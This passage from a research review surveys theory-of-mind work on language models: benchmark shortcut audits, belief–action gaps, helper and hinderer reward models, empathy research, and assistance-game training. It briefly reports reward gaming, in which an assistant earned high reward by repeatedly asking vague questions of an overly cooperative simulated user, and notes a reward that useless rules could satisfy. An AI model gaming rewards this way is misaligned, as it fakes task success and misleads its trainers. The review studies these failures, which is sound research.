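Lu and colleagues trained a model that beat GPT-4o, which scored 69% on Hi-ToM, but other results made them doubt that their model needed to reason about minds. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, rose from 24% to 86% on level-four questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly doubled its Hi-ToM score while its responses became 88% shorter. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the correct answers, worked about as well as training with rewards.

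The larger models did write useful reasoning. GPT-4o-mini answered 30.5% of the level-four questions correctly without help, and 77.3% when it could read the trained model's reasoning with the conclusion removed.

Before training, Sarangi and Salam's model did worse as questions became more nested, with accuracy falling from 65.8% at level one to 34.2% at level four. After training on levels one to three, it scored 73.3% at level one and 94.2% at level four. Training it only on level-four questions lowered its level-one accuracy to 35%. Reasoning through nested beliefs step by step shouldn't make one belief harder than four.

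### Right answers without minds

In an ExploreToM story that Lu and colleagues reproduce, Brody moves a typewriter to a cardboard box in the back room of a thrift store. Evelyn then comes in and moves it to a plastic storage bin. The question is which container Evelyn will search for the typewriter. You can reach the answer, the bin, by reasoning that she put it there herself and so knows where it is, or by naming the last container in the story without considering Evelyn at all.

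Suppose Evelyn puts the typewriter in the box and leaves, and Brody then moves it to the bin. The last container is still the bin, but Evelyn will look in the box. The shortcut works on a dataset only if stories like the first one outnumber stories like the second. Zhong and colleagues found that it gives the right answer to 72% of ExploreToM's questions about containers. Choosing the only room in the story, or the most prominent one, gives the right answer to 98% of the questions about rooms. Together the two rules correctly answer 87% of the whole dataset.

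In Hi-ToM, the answer is nearly always where the object was when the outermost character in the question left. In "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the tangerine is?", that character is Amy. This rule is right 95% of the time overall and 99% at levels three and four.

A simplified story suggests why the higher levels can be easier. Five people see an object and leave one at a time, and anyone still in the room may move it. Nobody learns of moves made after they leave, so the answer to a nested question is the object's location when the first of the named people left. A level-four question names four of the five people, so it includes the first person to leave 80% of the time. A model that ignores the names and always answers with the object's location when the first person left will therefore be right at least 80% of the time. At level one, this method is guaranteed to be right only 20% of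 the time. Real Hi-ToM stories have several scenes, so the percentages will differ.

The audit looks for such rules as follows:

1. Researchers give a language model a small sample of questions and answers, balanced across question types, and ask it to suggest shortcuts.
2. They write each suggestion as a short program that learns nothing, and run it on other questions from the dataset.
3. They flag the dataset if any program beats the baseline by at least 20 percentage points and chance is an unlikely explanation. The baseline is random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever scores higher.
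4. Separately, they measure how well surface features, such as an option's length or the words it shares with the story, predict which option is correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average of 0.15 or more also counts as a failure.

Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi all failed the audit. The audit passes or fails each dataset as a whole, so Zhong and colleagues chose the ones that passed and did not repair the others. It can also miss shortcuts that the language model doesn't identify.

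It may also sometimes be too strict. One of the rules that counted against ToMi is to answer with the last container whenever the question is where something "really" is. But that question isn't about anyone's belief, and finding the last container is the right way to answer it.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions about intentions are harder to answer by shortcut than questions about beliefs, because tracking an object through the story isn't enough to answer them. Most of these datasets barely test goal models. When they trained on ToMATO, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 90.5% on intentions and from 71.6% to 92.3% on desires, although the test questions came from the same dataset.

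### How far the three studies disagree

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Model size can't explain the differences, because all three used 7B models from the same family. Two of the studies ran nearly the same experiment and got nearly the same result. Training on ExploreToM lowered the Hi-ToM score from 44.4% to 37.1% in Sarangi and Salam's study and from 43.6% to 35.3% in Zhong and colleagues' study.

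The two studies differ mainly in their tests. Every dataset Lu and colleagues used to measure theory of mind later failed the audit. Their model improved on ToMi, which it hadn't trained on, and this could reflect a real skill, but ToMi's stories also come from templates in which people enter rooms and move things. Sarangi and Salam tested on OpenToM, which passed the audit, and found almost no improvement.

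Data that passed the audit did give better results in some respects. Zhong and colleagues' model, trained by reward only on OpenToM questions with one level of belief, scored 74.3% on questions with two levels, compared with 45.7% before training and 65.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers changed a few words in each story so that the correct answer changed, such as "like" to "dislike", accuracy fell by 8 points for the reward-trained model and 17 for the fine-tuned one.

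Transfer to a different dataset was much weaker. Training on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score by 2.9 points. The best of Sarangi and Salam's seven models gained 2.6 points on OpenToM, which they describe as no significant improvement. Zhong and colleagues also report a 9-point gain on ExploreToM, but ExploreToM failed their own audit, so it is a poor test of reasoning about minds. Their stronger result is that ordinary fine-tuning on OpenToM lowered the ToMATO score by 10.7 points, while training by reward did not lower it.

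None of this establishes what larger models would learn, or what a 7B model would learn from a much more varied set of questions.

### From a belief to a prediction

A language model can correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to predict what they will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker secretly replaces it with almond milk. The model can be asked what Noor thinks is in the pitcher or what she will do next.

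In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a dataset around this difference and found a large gap in the leading models of the time. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested smaller models on the same dataset. Llama-3.1-8B identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Presumably the model tended to predict what a fully informed person would do.

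Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, so much of the problem was that the model wasn't using the character's belief to make the prediction. Showing it solved examples instead raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66% but lowered its accuracy in judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14%. The gap was much smaller on OpenToM, at most 8.5 points.

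Oh and colleagues tried to train the missing step by having models write a short if-then rule before answering, such as "If Noor thinks the pitcher still has oat milk in it, she will pour from it." Models rewarded for correct answers in this format averaged 74.2% across four datasets, against 67% for models that reasoned freely. But the gain averaged more than 11 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, which both failed the audit, and only about 2 points on OpenToM. The reward also didn't depend on whether the rule was true, so a model could earn it with a useless rule and a correct answer.

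### From a prediction to a choice

Predicting what Noor will do is different from deciding how to respond. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call skill at predicting others "literal theory of mind" and skill at adapting to them "functional theory of mind". They found that language models playing simple games could be good at either one and poor at the other. People's predictions about others usually guide their choices, but *DialToM* (2026) points out that we can't assume the same of a language model.

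The example of the two posts makes the difference precise. Let $q$ be what the agent believes about its partner's goal $G$, and let $a$ be the action it takes. The reward it loses by not acting on its own belief is

$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{G\sim q}\left[r(a',G)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{G\sim q}\left[r(a,G)\right].$$

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that its partner will go left. Its expected reward is 0.8 if it goes right and 0.2 if it goes left, so going left loses it 0.6. Learning the partner's goal for certain would add only another 0.2, raising the expected reward from 0.8 to 1. Better training in reading goals could gain the agent that 0.2, but it would not recover the 0.6 the agent loses by going left.

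In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this measure to an agent acting alone. A language model moved through a grid with a key and a locked door, and its beliefs were about its own position, the key and the door. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into the wall anyway. Reasoning before acting made the model's choices fit its beliefs better, reducing the gap from 0.467 to 0.268. Its beliefs did not become more precise, as probes could then read its position less accurately.

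Adding a sentence to the model's written reasoning that recommended its second-favourite move usually made it switch. Editing its internal activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random edit did. Information about a partner might be just as easy to read and just as hard to use for control, but the experiment didn't test this because there was no partner.

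### Guiding, misleading and persuading

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which take both images and text, in a task with two characters. One knows which of two boxes contains a reward and must guide the other either to that box or away from it. Both characters move, turn and show facial expressions over ten rounds, and they talk in three of them. The box that opens at the end is the one the uninformed character has come closer to. That character isn't told whether the other means to help, so it has to judge the other's goal as well as follow its signals.

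No vision-language model was good at both giving signals and responding to them. Most gave confused signals. InternVL-14B moved and looked clearly towards the right box when it was meant to help, but it did little better as a team because the copy playing its partner barely responded. A hybrid system with a hand-built module for reasoning about others succeeded in every condition. Two InternVL models trained to imitate that system's individual actions got worse at cooperating. Yan and colleagues suggest rewarding models for the partner's final choice instead, so that success depends on the whole exchange.

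The prompt listed beliefs and preferences, so the models didn't fail simply because they couldn't work these out. But the models had at most 15 billion parameters, and no people played the game for comparison. The researchers also didn't separately measure how well each model could answer questions about its partner, so the results don't show how large the gap was between answering such questions and acting in the game.

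In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both in the same tasks with much stronger models. Several agents share a simulated house, but each has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may need to tell another, which can't enter the kitchen, that the fridge is open. Agents that knew everything could complete every task, which rules out clumsy movement as the main cause of failure. The table gives average success over single attempts.

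| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions passed on them | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions passed on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, none of which any of their seven models completed in all three attempts. On these tasks, models passed the belief questions much more often than they completed the tasks. On the standard tasks, however, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they passed the belief questions. The program that wrote the hard tasks used mostly examples that leading models had failed to complete, whereas the belief questions were not selected for failure. That difference alone would tend to produce a gap on the hard tasks.

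*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model will find out someone's goals in order to act on them. A persuader wants a target to choose one of three policies. The target doesn't know four facts about the policies. Learning two of them would lead it to choose the persuader's policy, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one, so the persuader has to know what the target cares about and select which facts to share. The target is a program that answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information.

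OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued. When it had to ask, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well in both conditions. But when the targets were human, o3 was more persuasive than people, probably because human targets also respond to rhetoric. A reward for persuading people could improve a model's rhetoric without giving it any reason to learn what they want.

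*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers three possible explanations for the gap between knowing and doing. The ability may be missing, the model may not use it unless prompted, or the model's information about others may not be connected to its choice of action. Reminders improve models' predictions about characters in stories, which favours the second explanation for that task. To test the third, the book proposes altering a model's beliefs about other players midway through a game such as Hanabi and seeing whether its moves change. Such games require players to use what others know without being asked about it.

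## Helpers and hinderers who share the same model of a goal

An agent that knows what another agent wants, and acts on that knowledge without error, may use it to help or to get in the way. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), described both kinds of agent with one reward function. For an agent $j$ that is watching agent $i$, it is

$$R_j(S, A_j) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{A_i}\left[R_i(S, A_i)\right] - c(S, A_j).$$

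Here $S$ is the state of the world, $A_j$ is what $j$ does and $c$ is the cost of doing it. The expectation is the reward that $j$ expects $i$ to get. To calculate it, $j$ needs a model of what $i$ wants and how $i$ will plan. The weight $\rho$, like $\lambda$ in Qi and Vul's formula, measures concern for the other, and is positive for helpers and negative for hinderers. Unlike Qi and Vul's players, who could see each other's payoffs, $j$ has to infer what $i$ wants.

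### A boulder in the path

Suppose a boulder lies partly across another agent's path. Moving it away or pushing it fully into the path lowers your reward by 1. Moving it away raises the other agent's expected reward by 0.8, while pushing it into the path lowers that reward by 0.8. Leaving it alone changes neither reward.

With $\rho = 2$, clearing the path gives $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$, while blocking it gives $2 \times (-0.8) - 1 = -2.6$. With $\rho = -2$, the values are swapped, so clearing gives $-2.6$ and blocking gives $0.6$.

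| ρ | Clearing the path | Blocking the path | Best choice | Gain from learning which of two goals the other has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | −2.6 | Clear it | 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −1.8 | Do nothing | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Do nothing | 0 |
| −1 | −1.8 | −0.2 | Do nothing | 0 |
| −2 | −2.6 | 0.6 | Block it | 0.6 |

The estimate of 0.8 is the same in every row because it depends on where the other agent is going and how the boulder affects its route, not on whether you wish it well. The middle rows also show that doing nothing is poor evidence of indifference, since acting is worth the effort only when $\rho$ is above 1.25 or below −1.25.

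In the last column, the other agent is equally likely to want a flower or a tree, each on its own path, and you have time to clear or block only one path. Changing the wrong path has no effect. If you don't know the goal, acting would change the other's reward by only 0.4 on average, too little to justify the cost, so you do nothing. If you know the goal, you gain 0.6.

A helper and a hinderer therefore gain exactly the same from a goal model, so rewarding agents for obstruction encourages them to learn one as much as rewarding them for assistance does. An agent with $\rho = 0$ gains nothing from a goal model in this setting, but it could if the other's actions affected its own payoff, as they did for the agents that learned to extort their opponents in the prisoner's dilemma.

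The researchers wrote the formula to keep $\rho$ separate from the estimate of the goal. This shows that the two can vary independently, but a trained network might not store them separately. A network trained only to help might learn which path to clear without learning the other agent's goal in a form that it could also use for blocking.

### Telling help from hindrance

If people think of each other in these terms, they could use inverse planning to judge whether someone is helping, but they would have to infer what both agents want as well as $\rho$. A large agent that pushes a small one towards the flower is helping if the small one wants the flower and hindering if it wants the tree. The push fits both explanations equally well, so the observer has to look at where the small agent was trying to go.

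Ullman and colleagues tested this by showing 20 adults 24 animated scenarios. Each showed a large and a small agent in a maze with a flower and a tree, and half of the mazes also had a boulder. The small agent wanted one of the two objects, but about 40% of its moves failed. The large agent could push both the boulder and the small agent. It either wanted one of the objects for itself or wanted to help or hinder the small agent. Participants judged the agents' goals at four points in each scenario, for a total of 96 stimuli.

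The researchers compared the average judgements of the large agent's goal with two models. One used inverse planning, and the other combined ten visual cues, such as how far the large agent had just moved and how close each agent was to each object.

| What people judged | Correlation with inverse planning | Correlation with visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | .83 | .77 |
| Flower | .79 | .85 |
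| Tree | .77 | .90 |
| Helping | .86 | .67 |
| Hindering | .81 | .66 |
| Helping as opposed to hindering | .73 | .44 |

A model based on visual cues predicted people's judgements about the flower and the tree slightly better than inverse planning did. It was also just as good at separating an interest in objects from an interest in the other agent. But it could not tell helping from hindering, and often rated the two about equally likely when people were sure. In one scenario, the large agent took a step that blocked the small one's way. That step strongly shifted both people's judgements and the inverse planning model's ratings towards hindering, but eight frames later the cue model still rated neither as clearly more likely.

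The researchers fitted the cue model directly to participants' judgements, which should have given it an advantage. They also chose some settings of the inverse planning model because they fitted well, so neither model's correlations are pure predictions. A better test is whether the cue model transfers to new scenarios. When the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, its correlation with participants' judgements fell to .42, and the reverse test gave .36. Moving a boulder out of someone's way looks nothing like pushing them towards a flower, although both raise their expected reward.

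People's idea of helping is somewhat broader than the formula. In one scenario, the large agent pushed the small one when it was already close to the flower, then went off to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model did not classify it as help because a helper could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help someone pursue a goal they think is very unlikely to be reached, which an agent with this reward function would never do.

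### Understanding people without caring about them

The maze experiment is about how people interpret others, and those interpretations could be wrong in treating understanding and caring as separable. Psychologists have tested this directly on people by distinguishing cognitive empathy, which is understanding what others think and feel, from affective empathy, which is feeling some of it oneself. Affective empathy is a plausible source of a positive $\rho$, though the two aren't the same, since you can wish someone well without sharing their feelings.

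Psychopathy, a set of personality traits that includes callousness and manipulation, has long seemed the clearest case of understanding others without caring about them. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (2023) recounts early descriptions of highly psychopathic people who understood emotional information well but didn't use it to guide their behaviour. Some later evidence is consistent with this. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* (2022), prisoners' psychopathy scores were not significantly related to how well they could read mental states from pictures of eyes ($r = .09$).

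However, *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory-of-mind tasks ($r = -.13$). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the more psychopathic of two randomly chosen people will do better on the task about 46% of the time. The result was similar for tasks that require people to separate their own perspective from someone else's. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (2024) cites two other meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy.

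The claim that psychopathic people understand others perfectly well is therefore too strong. But a correlation of −.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores, so poor understanding can't be the main reason for their callousness.

The boulder example suggests one way the small deficit might arise. Someone who cares little about others gains less from learning what they want, and so may get less practice at working it out. Correlations can't test this, but *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* (2020) describes an experiment consistent with it. Psychopathic people watched videos of hand movements and showed less activity than others in brain areas involved in empathy. When the researchers told them to empathise with the person in the video, the difference shrank. At least part of the difference therefore seems to come from inclination rather than ability.

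A person who cares less about others may even avoid some mistakes in judging what they think. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025), Gillespie and Abu-Akel tested 92 healthy adults with a film about social situations. Those who scored higher on meanness, a psychopathic trait, less often read too much into other people's minds.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about whether bullies understand others. In *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* (2022), Imuta, Song and colleagues combined 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents. They found no significant relationship between bullying and theory of mind, but bullies and those who joined in scored lower on empathy, with correlations between −.11 and −.22. The average bully therefore fits neither the early assumption that bullies fail to understand their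 effect on victims nor the 1999 proposal by Sutton and colleagues that bullies may be skilled manipulators who use their understanding of others to hurt them.

The average may combine two groups whose results cancel out. Some adolescents bully to gain social power and seem to be good at reading people, while others lash out at perceived threats and seem to be slightly worse at it. The studies also tested theory of mind with tasks but measured empathy with questionnaires. Even cognitive empathy, which should be nearly the same ability as theory of mind, was associated with less bullying when children, parents or teachers rated it.

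Imuta and colleagues suggest that these ratings reflect whether children are inclined to think about others' feelings, not whether they are able to. They cite a finding that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy account for only about 1% of the variation in how well they perform on tests of it. If so, a child's inclination to take others' perspectives predicts bullying, but their ability to do so doesn't. A more mundane possibility is that some children describe themselves favourably on every questionnaire, and so also under-report their bullying.

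### Why theory of mind goes with kindness in children

Children with better theory of mind are slightly kinder, so understanding and caring aren't completely unrelated in people. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to 12 and found a correlation of .19 between theory of mind and prosocial behavior. The correlation held for helping, cooperating and comforting, and was a little stronger from the age of six. By the same calculation as before, the child with better theory of mind is also the kinder one in about 56% of pairs. The later review of bullying found correlations of .24 to .27 between theory of mind and defending victims.

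Ullman and colleagues' formula would produce a positive correlation between understanding and helping even if understanding had no effect on caring. In the flower and tree example, suppose that 70% of children have $\rho = 2$ and the rest have $\rho = 0$. Among children who can tell which object the other wants, 70% will clear the right path. None of the children who can't tell will do so, though just as many of them want to help. Helping well requires knowing what the other person wants, so in a mostly well-disposed group, children who are better at reading goals will help more. In a group with mostly negative $\rho$, children who are better at reading goals would do more harm.

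We would also expect this correlation if understanding did lead to caring. A child who notices that a classmate is upset may start to feel concerned, while one who misses it has nothing to be concerned about. Caring could also lead to understanding, if children who care about others pay them more attention and learn more. For defenders, Imuta and colleagues add that children who understand others may become popular, which gives them the standing to confront a bully. They also suggest that defending victims may make children popular and give them more social practice. Measurements taken at a single time can't distinguish these explanations.

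The relationship may also not be positive at every age. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* (2016), a stranger asked children and adolescents to help with an optional extra task. Children with better theory of mind helped more, but adolescents with better theory of mind helped less. One experiment is weak evidence, but the meta-analysis of kindness doesn't contradict it, since it included no one older than 12.

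### Greedy, fair and selfless language models

To find out whether modelling others changes an agent's motivation, researchers would have to vary the two separately. This is hard with children, but with language models they can at least try to set each one by instruction. Yadav, Lan and colleagues tried this with a version of the ultimatum game in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025). A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection the proposer makes a new offer, for up to five rounds, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

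The instructions made each player greedy, fair or selfless. The researchers call these prosocial beliefs, though they are closer to motives. Both players also received one of five instructions about reasoning:

- no instruction to reason
- think step by step
- describe your own beliefs, desires and intentions
- describe the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions
- describe both players'

Six models each played ten games in each of the 45 combinations, for a total of 2,700 games. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

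The models nearly always chose a strategy that suited the assigned motive. Greedy proposers called their opening offer greedy in 896 of 899 games, fair ones called theirs fair in 848 of 900, and selfless ones called theirs generous in 740 of 899. A correction in October 2026 withdrew an earlier finding that greedy proposers came closer to human behaviour when they departed from their motive.

The reasoning instructions mattered much less. Yadav and colleagues measured how far each offer was from what they would expect of a person with the same motive. For example, they would expect a greedy person to keep at least $7. Describing the other player's mind brought opening offers about $0.16 closer to the expected range than thinking step by step did. But giving no reasoning instruction brought them $0.14 closer, so hardly any of this improvement can come from thinking about the other player.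 For accepted offers, describing both players' minds brought the amount $0.25 closer. Seven of the eight significant effects of reasoning disappeared once the researchers accounted for the similarity between repeated games of the same combination, while the effects of the proposer's motive remained.

Greedy and selfless proposers made opening offers about $0.60 further from their expected range than fair ones did. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative makes it hard for them to play extreme characters, but the study did not compare these models with ones that lacked such training. They also ran some of the combinations on newer models. The table gives the average amount the proposer kept when both players were Claude Opus 4.8, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

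| Proposer and responder | No reasoning instruction | Describe both players' minds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and fair | $5.00 (5.0) | $5.00 (5.0) |
| Greedy and greedy | $5.00 (5.0) | $5.00 (4.9) |
| Greedy and selfless | $9.00 (1.0) | $8.90 (1.0) |
| Selfless and fair | $0 (4.6) | $3.00 (2.6) |
| Selfless and greedy | $0 (1.0) | $0 (1.0) |

An even split does not prove that the proposer meant to be fair. Yadav and colleagues interpret the even splits as a failure to be greedy, but their own scores suggest otherwise, because the proposers in those games all opened with offers in the greedy range, asking for at least $7. The responders kept refusing until the last round or close to it, when another refusal could leave both players with nothing. A greedy player who expects any less generous offer to be refused will then offer half. Against a selfless responder, a proposer with the same instructions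 kept about $9.

In the fourth row, a selfless proposer tried to give everything away, and a fair responder refused for several rounds. When both players were instructed to describe each other's minds as well as their own, they agreed sooner and on a less lopsided split. The proposer's motive was the same, and its opening offers were still in the selfless range, so reasoning about the responder may have helped it find a split the responder would accept. But the responder received the instruction too, and each cell contains only ten games. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same instruction reduced what a greedy proposer kept against a selfless responder from $8.50 to $5.50, while Claude's share in that pairing barely changed.

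The experiment separates modelling from motivation less cleanly than its design suggests. The researchers varied how much the models wrote about the other player but didn't measure whether the models identified that player's motive correctly, and a proposer has no evidence about the responder before its first offer. Models told to describe both minds also had to restate their own desires, which could have strengthened the assigned motive. The researchers also told every proposer, even the selfless ones, that its goal was to maximise its own share, which may explain some of the selfless proposers' shortfall.

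Still, the same model with the same reasoning instruction took most of the money when told to be greedy and gave it all away when told to be selfless. Its ability to reason about the other player did not determine how it used that ability. In these games the researchers supplied the motive in a sentence or two, but developers who train a model by reward have to shape its motives less directly.

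## Assistants rewarded for meeting a goal they must infer

One way to shape a motive by reward is to make the reward depend on what somebody else wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this as a game between a human and an assistant, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

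$$R(s, a_H, a_A; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a_H$ and $a_A$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$.

The assistant can earn more reward by working out $\theta$, but only if it then does things that are good according to $\theta$. Training in this game therefore pushes the assistant both to model the goal and to use that model to help, whereas a prediction loss pushes it only to model the goal. An assistant that used its goal model to get in the way, as the hinderers with the boulder did, would lose reward.

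The assistant is supposed to learn what the human wants without coming to want it for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that can tell from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, but shouldn't want coffee itself. The robot's objective in the game is always to do well by the human, and learning about coffee changes only its goal model.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, the human makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Making two staples is worth 1.02 to her, and making one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, a robot that infers she prefers staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of both, worth 50. Making one of each therefore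 loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 later.

### When to act, watch or ask

Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 for helping with the right goal, −1 for helping with the wrong one, and 0 for doing nothing. If two goals are equally likely, acting at once earns 0 on average. The assistant could instead watch the human's first steps, losing 0.1 for the delay. If those steps point to the true goal 81% of the time, whichever goal it is, watching and then acting earns an average of $0.81 - 0.19 - 0.1 = 0.52$. Asking the human would reveal the goal, but it takes up the human's time.

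| Probability of the likelier goal at the start | Act at once | Watch, then act | Ask at a cost of 0.3 | Ask at a cost of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, asking is best when the penalty for asking is 0.3, and watching is best when it is 0.6. In the last row, watching is a waste of time, just as the cue was with the partner who went left 90% of the time.

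The best choice also depends on how bad a mistake would be and how easily it could be corrected. If helping with the wrong goal were worth −5, acting at 81% certainty would be worth −0.14 even before subtracting the penalty for watching, so the assistant should ask or do nothing. If instead the human can correct a mistake for a total penalty of 0.2, and the assistant then achieves the right goal, acting on even odds is worth 0.9, which is better than asking under either penalty for a question.

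In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation explicitly. Their system lists what the user might want, simulates the user's answers and corrections, and asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when given examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions asked about five times as many but satisfied only 44% of preferences.

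Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let them reason for longer about ambiguous questions, the models asked for very little clarification, and their answers did not consistently improve.

### Building a house from an unseen plan

Early experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the block-building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the human can see the plan of the house they are building. Both players gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake. The assistant trains with a simulated human, and the researchers test it on houses it has never seen.

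The first assistant, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO, built essentially none of the house. Early in training it was poor at predicting where blocks should go, so placing them usually lost reward, and it learned to place hardly any. Like the assistant facing even odds, it had nothing to gain by acting. But it also had to learn to infer the goal while learning to act on it, from a reward that depended partly on what the human did.

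AssistanceZero separates predicting the human's goal from choosing the assistant's actions. Its recurrent network has four outputs: a probability for each type of block at each location, a prediction of the human's next action, an estimate of future reward, and a choice of action. A search procedure then tries out possible sequences of moves, picking an action for the assistant, drawing a human action from the predictions, and scoring the result by averaging the reward over the predicted goals. Training teaches the network to choose the actions the search favoured and to predict the true plan, which is available during training.

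Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods using two simulated humans, one that imitated real players and one that combined imitation with planning.

| Simulated human | Assistant | Blocks the human placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
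| Imitation and planning | None | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Trained to copy an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

A model of the goal could help the assistant earn the shared reward, but training with PPO produced little useful help. The successful method added both a prediction loss, with the true goal as its label, and search during training, so its success can't be attributed to the prediction loss alone. The comparison with copying an expert is less informative because the demonstrations came from only nine building sessions.

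Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of the two trained assistants, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the assistant trained by copying 1.7, and the expert 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them, so it was treating the correction as evidence about the plan rather than about a single block.

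### Learning to ask

In simpler settings, a shared reward can be enough for an assistant to learn to infer a goal. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained two agents on a joint reward, and only one of them knew which objects to collect.

The assistant learned to move into its partner's view beside an object, in effect asking whether the partner wanted it, and the partner learned to answer by stepping closer only if it did.

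In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B in a similar way. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the model asked. The model then wrote its own description and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered.

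Training taught the model to find out what users wanted by asking questions, but did not make it better at guessing. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask any questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%.

The skill carried over to 76 people who looked at a picture and wrote their own requests for it. The trained model's images came closer to the picture than the untrained model's, even though people answered fewer questions on average (2.8, compared with 4.9). However, the questions and answers were longer with the trained model, and people with vague or changing wishes may be harder to help than people looking at a fixed target.

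### Learning from the wrong human

All this training needs a simulated user, and an assistant may learn to rely on that user's quirks. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed more of its goal whenever the assistant asked a vague question. The assistant learned to keep asking whether there was anything else, which earned a high reward in training but failed in situations that called for precise questions. Because vague questions were an easier way to earn reward, the assistant had no pressure to learn a model of the user's goal.

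Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users to measure how much the choice of simulated user matters. They then tested the assistants with 283 people. Training with a language model told to play a user brought no detectable gain: people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulated user fine-tuned on real conversations 58% of the time.

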